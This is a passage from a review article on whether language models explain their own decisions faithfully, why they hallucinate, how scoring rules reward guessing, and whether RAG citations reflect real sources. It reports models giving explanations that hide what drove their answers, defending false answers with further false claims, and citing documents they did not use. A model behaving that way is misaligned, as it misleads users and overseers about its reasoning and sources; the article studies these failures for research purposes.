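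Part of the gain also comes from the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the first model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for the other three. All the predictors were language models, so how much explanations would help a person is still unknown.

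### Highly misleading explanations

Explanations that help on average can still do harm in particular cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict incorrectly after reading it, which happened with 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the definition does not require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

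Their clearest example is a traffic dilemma in which a self-driving car kills four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The principle still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

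The result looks like an unstated preference for sparing women, but one pair of answers cannot establish that. It could also be due to chance. In another dilemma with equal numbers, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice may well change the next time. Chance is a less convincing explanation here, however, because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

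Hidden social bias does not seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most for the task. Small biases, such as the preference for minority religions in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, could still go undetected in this kind of analysis.

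### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

Researchers can also ask the model to supply the changed input. For example, a doctor might ask what would have to change for the model to rate a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as low risk. The model might reply that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. To test this claim, the doctor describes the same man with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation and checks whether the model rates him as low risk.

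*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) checks whether an edit is valid, meaning that it flips the model's answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would flip it. A blood pressure of 80 might also flip the answer, but it would tell the doctor very little about the point at which the answer changes. To find that point, the researchers collected each model's answer for every possible combination of features in three simplified tasks, such as predicting income from age and education. Each task had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations.

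When the prompt simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models' edits nearly always changed their answers but were often much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but on house prices its edits went past the decision boundary by an average of 42% of the full range. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models' edits were usually too small to change their answers. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

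Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews as little as possible so that the models' own verdicts would flip. The models also edited pairs of sentences to flip their answers about whether one sentence followed from the other. Faithfulness, defined as the share of edits that flipped the answer, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edited texts stayed close to the originals.

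The two sets of measures do not conflict. Kalyvas and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what Mayne, Kearns and colleagues call "validity". But closeness, which Kalyvas and colleagues measure, is how much of the original text survives. Minimality is how far an edit goes beyond what was needed to flip the model's verdict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues can measure this because they know the model's answer to every possible input. The same model could do well on closeness and badly on minimality. For example, changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a long review leaves nearly every word in place, but it may go far beyond what was needed to flip the verdict. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that their models found the smallest possible edits.

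Findings differ on the effect of model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement may happen below that size. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings. At 12 points per doubling, that is a gain of more than 70 points out of a possible 100, so the trend has to flatten. NSG follows a similar pattern, rising steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showing no clear trend among proprietary models. The tasks may also matter, because the words that make a review positive are in the text, whereas the price line in the housing task is a fact about the model itself.

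A high flip rate is only modest evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent writer can turn a good review into a bad one and flip most readers' verdicts. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. This made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but less faithful, since fewer edits flipped the answer.

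### The semantic invariance test

A self-report can also change when it should stay the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) kept a model's situation fixed and changed only the language around it. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of getting data accepted by a system that rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 (at ease) to 7. Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs and does not assume that a model feels anything.

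The models could also use a tool described as clearing their processing strain and returning them to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs in the study completed the task. A tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rating fell by 1.48 points after the supposed reset and not at all after the status check. Most of the effect came from the reset tool's description. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even with instructions to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

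The models chose when to use the tool. If they used it when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings might have fallen somewhat anyway, although the results for the status check suggest that this was not the main cause. A harder problem is that the ratings may have been faithful. The description may have altered some internal state that the ratings then tracked correctly, much as a sugar pill can reduce the pain a patient feels. Szeider accepts this possibility, but his narrower conclusion, that the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going, holds either way. The test also covers reports of a state, not reasons for a decision, so it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot's account of its ibuprofen advice would be faithful.

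### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests are unsuited to language models. One of their objections is that when an answer flips after a change, it may have flipped by chance.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how much randomness matters for NSG by calculating the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal score was 77.8% and the measured score was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but less than half of it. The results of the 2025 study of self-written counterfactuals were also robust to changes in wording. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed to flip the answer failed under all 50 wordings.

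Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to prompt sensitivity. Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change a model's answer, so a changed answer may reflect the wording rather than the factor being tested. NSG is partly protected from this problem because the predictor sees the same pair of questions with and without the explanation. An erratic change is hard to predict either way, so it lowers the maximum score a model can reach but does not make a poor explanation look good. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on Qwen3-32B, NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. Szeider's test is meant to detect sensitivity to wording. His control tool shows that relief language has a particular effect, but the test cannot show whether a model's self-reports are more suggestible than its other output.

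Their remaining objection is that many tests delete or insert words, which can produce text unlike anything a user would write. The model may refuse to answer, or it may ignore the damaged text and rely on general knowledge. Models sometimes still label a text positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. NSG avoids most of this problem by using existing records, although software generated the traffic dilemmas and the employee dataset is synthetic. The objection applies more to the film reviews because the model edits them itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may pick up on patterns in machine-written text, which could let it pass a test without revealing what its decisions depend on.

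NSG withstands the objections best of these measures, but Herrewijnen and colleagues leave predictability out of their discussion because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. NSG's biggest weakness is that its main experiments cover yes-or-no questions about short profiles, and nobody has settled how to apply the method to open-ended text like the advice the lithium patient received.

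### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Ordinary post-training may already improve faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of OLMo 3's training and found that it generally rose during post-training, reaching 34.3% in the final version of the largest reasoning model. Two other groups trained models directly for faithfulness.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, first had to find something to train on. Nobody can write out correct self-explanations in advance, because what is correct depends on how the particular model behaves. They therefore built approximate ones. Given a sentence such as "I hate waking up early", they hid each word in turn and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer fell:

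influence of a word = P(answer | full sentence) − P(answer | sentence with the word hidden)

The researchers used the word with the largest influence as the explanation. They trained two older Tulu-2 models, derived from Llama 2, to name this word, black it out, or replace it so that the answer would flip. They counted how often removing or replacing the word the model chose flipped the answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment questions, training raised the rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blacking out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing. Some other combinations got worse. The low rates are partly due to the one-word limit, since hiding a single word often leaves the answer unchanged. Even the explanations the researchers had built for training on sentiment passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

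The gains transferred reliably to new tasks only in the format where the model named the word. After training on sentiment, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and by 4.4 on news topics. In the other two formats, models struggled with tasks they had not trained on. But training in one format improved performance in the others, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to answer in one format.

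Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with reinforcement learning. They inserted either a random word or a suggestion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that had not. Their score is the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A model that always mentions insertions scores 0, as does one that never mentions them.

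On new questions from the training datasets, the score for suggestions rose from 0.04 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.61 for Qwen. The researchers also tried simpler training, in which models only answered yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. This made models better at detecting the influence, but they still left it out of their explanations.

The trained models transferred better to unseen datasets when the insertions were suggestions than when they were random words. Qwen scored 0.69 and Llama 0.25 with suggestions, but only 0.09 and 0.07 with random words. Cheah and colleagues' text and results table differ on how well Llama transferred between the two kinds of insertion. The text gives a score of 0.18 for transfer from random words to suggestions, but the table lists 0.06 for that direction and 0.18 for the reverse.

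Even the larger gains need some caution. The researchers determined which insertions changed the answer only once, before training, and kept using those labels as the model changed. As they acknowledge, some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. The scoring is also crude, because software only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. In one example, inserting "tutorially" had turned an answer option into "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion". Llama's explanation earned the reward by saying that the character would not worry about being organized in a "tutorially fashion", though it never said that the inserted word had changed the answer.

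## Hallucination: false statements inside explanations

A chatbot could accurately tell the lithium patient why it warned her and still be wrong about how ibuprofen affects her kidneys. Models state falsehoods as fluently as facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes these falsehoods to two stages of development. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some false statements likely, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

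*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* in April, develops the argument further. In November 2025, the researchers had asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted to not knowing or asked for context.

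### Errors from learning to predict text

Models repeat falsehoods from their training data, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if every training document were true. Their proof compares generating statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take all the plausible texts a model might produce and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The model becomes a classifier if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The test for this classifier draws half its texts from the training distribution, which are all valid, and picks the other half at random from the errors. The theorem is

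err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of training text those texts make up.

The proof covers the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts a false text, the model must generate that text with probability above 1/|E|. The text appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), which gives the factor of 2. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model must have given that text a low probability, at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model produces such low-probability texts about as often, in total, as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability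 of at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest.

Suppose a model's classifier gets 10% of the test wrong on birthdays. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.005. Doubling the classifier's error rate gives 0.20. If δ is 0.02, the model must be wrong at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 0.175, or 17.5%, of the time.

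The theorem holds for any model trained on error-free text, but it is informative only when the two subtracted terms are small. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is useless. A request for a mechanism has many wrong answers, but also many valid wordings, which count toward |V|. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model that gave high-probability texts too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities.

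### Facts that appear only once

A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species she has seen only once, can estimate that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays a model is asked for will probably be missing from the data. Because the training text often gives a date for people like these, a calibrated model will often give one too, but it has to guess the date.

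With sr for the share of training examples that are facts seen only once, N for the number of examples and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Its third term matters more than the simplified version of the result suggests. For a million examples, it subtracts about 12 percentage points, which would reduce a bound of 20% to less than 8%. For a billion examples, it subtracts only half a percentage point.

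This theorem needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect that relaxing the assumptions about wording and the mix of questions would raise the error rate.

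A language model can infer that lithium interacts with ibuprofen from what it has learned about other NSAIDs. A detail such as the average rise in lithium levels is harder to infer, and it may appear only once or twice in the training data. An explanation may therefore be right about the general principle and wrong about the numbers that make it look precise.

Models also make errors for reasons other than having seen a fact only once. They rarely get capital cities wrong, as the theory would suggest, but they have often invented references to publications, even though real publications are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", because models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning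 trace and correctly counted one.

### Objections to the statistical account

The bounds apply to a model straight after pretraining, and post-training can change its calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but that would not matter to its users. The website Live in the Future therefore overstated the *Nature* paper's findings when it wrote that the paper explains why hallucination is "structurally inevitable".

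A 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which the newer work extends, has similar limits. According to *Innovation* (2026), it applies to calibrated models in a world where few plausible statements are true and no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. Such models must hallucinate if the probability of the unseen facts exceeds an error term. Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable because there are functions that no computer can calculate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts their conclusion but argues that it need not matter in practice.

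Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes of hallucination, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis does not separate the two empirically. The difference matters in practice because a search tool could supply a missing fact, while a habit of guessing calls for different rewards. The paper tries to separate the causes by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply to each would be different.

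*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) lists three findings that a gap in knowledge does not explain. Models make false statements about things they otherwise get right, one false claim makes another more likely, and changing a model's internal representations can reduce hallucination without adding data or parameters. A gap in knowledge is therefore an incomplete explanation of hallucination, but the findings are consistent with the theorems, which set a minimum for errors and leave room for other causes.

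### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests and finds that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

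A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with confidence c, the expected score of an answer is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 50% confident can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering pays. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the *Nature* paper has the correct figure.)

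Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to the penalty. They also want existing tests to adopt this, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence hallucination when developers use the scores to choose models and training methods. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of today's hallucination results from it.

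### True conclusions with false reasons

A model can get more wrong in an explanation than in a bare answer. If the chatbot gives the right warning but bases it on the invented liver enzyme mechanism, a test that grades only the warning would mark it correct. But the patient could draw a false conclusion from the mechanism, such as that any painkiller that avoids the liver is safe.

*PHRBench* (2026), a test by researchers in Singapore, China and the United States, measures how a model handles a false statement separately from whether its final answer is right. The researchers took 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming and added either a true passage or one containing a falsehood, such as a broken scientific rule, a misreported condition or an outdated theory. A model given the liver enzyme claim might build on it, work around it without comment, or point out that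 it is wrong. The model can reach the right answer in all three cases, and it can also correct the falsehood but still get the question wrong.

Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false passage than with the true one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. In the Qwen3 family, the drop grew with model size, from 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 10.8 at 235 billion, although larger models also corrected falsehoods more often. Relatively few responses both corrected the falsehood and reached the right answer. Some of the accuracy gap may exist because the true passages helped the models, even though the researchers wrote them to avoid giving away the answer.

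Here the falsehoods came from the researchers, but users can also introduce them by asking a "why" question with a false premise. For example, "Why does ibuprofen slow the breakdown of lithium in the liver?" asks for the mechanism of something that doesn't happen. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, that model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

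A model can also reach a correct answer through false steps that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues describe a triangle calculation with a wrong side but a correct total. Such an answer raises the model's accuracy score, even though a student who copied the method would learn a mistake.

### False answers defended by further false claims

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues showed that an early mistake can lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject. They asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

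The models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. On the prime number and flight questions, at least, a model can't do enough computation before its first word to work out the answer, so that word is often wrong. The word stays in the context, and the text that follows is likely to support it. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 equals 9677. The product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime.

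Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false supporting claims and asked the same model about them in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. These figures may overstate the models' ability to detect errors, because a model that tended to answer "no" to any check would also score well. Even so, many of the false claims were not simply due to gaps in knowledge.

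Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, but these figures are weak evidence of the models' general accuracy. The correct answer was "yes" for every prime number and "no" for every senator and flight question, so a model that consistently leaned toward the wrong answer would fail a whole set. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions and to at most 10% on the prime numbers and 30% on the flight questions. When GPT-4 still failed, its answer contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time, and some correct answers relied on invalid steps.

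Both models are obsolete, and reasoning models do not have to commit to a conclusion in the first word of the answer. In experiments from July 2026, Chakrabarti looked for the same effect in longer answers by open-weight models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, so the chance of an unsupported claim rose from about 29% after a supported claim to roughly 50% after an unsupported one.

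Two false claims may appear together because they concern the same obscure subject. To limit this problem, Chakrabarti also looked only at answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. He then adjusted the models' next-token probabilities as they wrote. He did this where the probabilities differed sharply from a stronger model's, making the disagreement more even across tokens without changing its average. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. This is better evidence that early errors contribute to later ones, though some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chakrabarti did not test whether a model would reject its later claims when asked about them separately.

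Chakrabarti's results do not support his conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. On LongFact++, a test of long factual answers, the estimated error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose by 152.8%, from 11.1% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. The rate for the smallest Qwen3 rose by only 13.9%, from 63.0% to about 72%. The larger model was far more accurate throughout, although its error rate rose faster. Because both models made more errors towards the end, a reader of a long explanation has reason to check its last paragraphs more carefully than its first.

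### Current error rates

Published hallucination rates range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because studies count different things. In one test, for example, GPT-5.2 answered prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access judged 0.8% of the model's individual claims incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card.

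Longer explanations are more likely to include a false statement because they contain more claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an explanation with 20 claims would contain at least one error about 15% of the time. If errors cluster, as Chakrabarti's results suggest, fewer explanations would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

The highest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent company Artificial Analysis that asks factual questions without web search. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on it in April 2026, at 57%. CometAPI, which sells access to models, gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.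 GPT-5.5 didn't answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. The two rates alone don't establish CometAPI's conclusion that Claude is 2.4 times less likely to fabricate details, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer opportunities to be wrong.

| Model and test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ChatGPT-style conversations | Individual claims that were wrong | 0.8% |
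| GPT-5.2, ChatGPT-style conversations | Responses with at least one major error | 5.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, multilingual facts | Questions answered wrongly | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | Questions answered wrongly | about 37% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 86% |

Anthropic's reports on its newer models are mixed. It describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but it found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. More reasoning does not guarantee fewer false statements. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes two studies that found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models on factual questions, although the models they tested are now old.

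None of these tests reliably shows how often a long explanation goes wrong. Short factual tests favour obscure details, so they probably exaggerate the risk for a common question such as the patient's. They also stop after one claim, so they can't show how an early mistake affects later ones, and they don't check whether the reasons support the conclusion. The test on ChatGPT-style conversations comes closest, but counting wrong claims would still miss an explanation in which every statement is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

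### Withholding answers and its cost

Developers can also use the same scoring rule in reinforcement learning, subtracting points for false answers and giving zero for abstaining, so that the model becomes more likely to abstain when it would probably be wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that several recent methods penalise hallucination in this way.

Training a model to abstain when its confidence is low has a drawback even when it works perfectly. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it should abstain on all of them, which avoids 40 wrong answers but also withholds 60 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, as may be true for drug doses but probably not for quiz questions.

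Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off with a procedure that involves no training. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The shares below are calculated from the reported scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, wrong and withheld without the check | Right, wrong and withheld with the check |
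|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the stated penalty was 1 point per error, the check raised all four models' scores. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often but still too rarely. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

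Agreement between answers is also less informative in long explanations. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly, and high values suggest that the model is guessing. Chakrabarti found that it was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. Once a mistake is in the context, a model tends to continue from it consistently, so a consistency check is more likely to miss the later errors.

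Recent Claude models differ in how often they abstain. Mythos Preview answered only 12.1% of the multilingual questions incorrectly, but it replied "unsure" to 55.2% and answered about a third correctly. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without web search, the later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score.

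A model rarely needs to withhold a whole explanation, because it may have good grounds for the conclusion and poor grounds for the mechanism. The lithium patient needs a firm warning and should be told that specialists disagree about the exact site in the kidney. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining do not cover this kind of answer. A model trained only to choose between answering and abstaining might leave out the warning because it doubts the mechanism, or state the mechanism as confidently as the warning.

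## Citations and retrieval as a check

Developers can have a model attach a reference to a doubtful claim, rather than state the claim alone or withhold it. If the chatbot cites the FDA label for its warning about ibuprofen, the lithium patient can read the relevant passage herself. The citation makes the warning easier to check, but she cannot tell from it whether the chatbot got the warning from the label.

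### From search to references

The usual way to produce answers with references is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's context. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, in the most common setup the software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector too and retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to that one.

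Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, instead used a system that began with a keyword search. They split Wikipedia into 100-token passages and put the page title at the start of each. For every question, the search picked out 30 passages, a second program reranked them, and the top five went to the model along with the question. The model was Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to write answers with references. It predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without references, and then wrote a version with them.

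Each stage can introduce an error. The search may return a poor source, such as a forum post claiming that ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium. A model that repeats and cites the post accurately still gives a false answer.

Even when the source is good, the model may misread it. For example, it might turn the FDA label's advice on more frequent blood tests into an absolute ban. Short passages increase the risk because they may end just before a qualifying sentence.

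The model may also add a claim from memory, because nothing in the procedure restricts it to the retrieved text. It could write that NSAIDs raise lithium levels by blocking a liver enzyme and cite the label, which supports only the first claim.

Finally, the software may add references after the model has written the answer. Some systems search for documents that match the finished answer. Others give the model documents to read but run a separate search for references once the answer is complete. Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of reference unfaithful by design, because the answer already existed when the software looked for them.

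### Supportive and used citations

A citation is supportive if the document backs up the claim, even if the model didn't use the document to produce it. Suppose a chatbot answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have answered from memory and then found a page that agreed. The reader can't tell which from the answer and the citation, because they look the same in both cases.

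Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. It can also lead to a visibly bad citation, such as a page that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife. They count a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is stricter than the usual one, which concerns only what produced the output.

If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should lead the model to change its statement or base it on something else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the references if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this second condition.

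The researchers had Command R+ answer questions from a set of 1,444 asked by real users. They took short statements with citations from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the world's largest penguin. They added each statement to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The words "Emperor penguin" alone don't show which penguin is largest, so the model has no good reason to cite the document.

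The new answer repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. The table shows how often the model then cited the altered document as the source.

| Document to which the researchers added the statement | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

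In an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the model up to 57% of the time cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment does not measure the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, which could be much lower or higher. The passage that the model had originally cited was also still available, so the model may have drawn on it and added the altered document as an extra reference. A passage about penguins that ends in "Emperor penguin" also looks more like evidence than a random passage does, which may be why the rates for relevant documents are so much higher.

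The result for random documents is harder to dismiss. In 116 of 936 cases, adding a few matching words was enough to make the model cite a document unrelated to the question. The model was citing something that probably had no influence on its answer, whereas in planted-hint experiments a model leaves out something that did. Wallat and colleagues tested only a compressed version of one 2024 model, and they acknowledge that the added text may have changed how the model reached its answer.

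If a citation supports a claim, the lithium patient can use it to check the claim, even if the model never used the cited document. But she might also assume that the chatbot based its advice on the drug's label. If the FDA revised the label, a chatbot that relied on it would change its advice, while one that answered from memory could repeat the old advice and cite the new label.

### How often references support the text

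*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. For example, a study of lithium in healthy young volunteers might support a claim about blood levels but still be a poor guide for a 75-year-old with weak kidneys.

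SourceCheckup, a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares the statements in a chatbot's medical answers with the sources the chatbot cites for them. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the tests showed that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval. Full support is a demanding standard for a long answer, because a single unsupported statement is enough to fail it.

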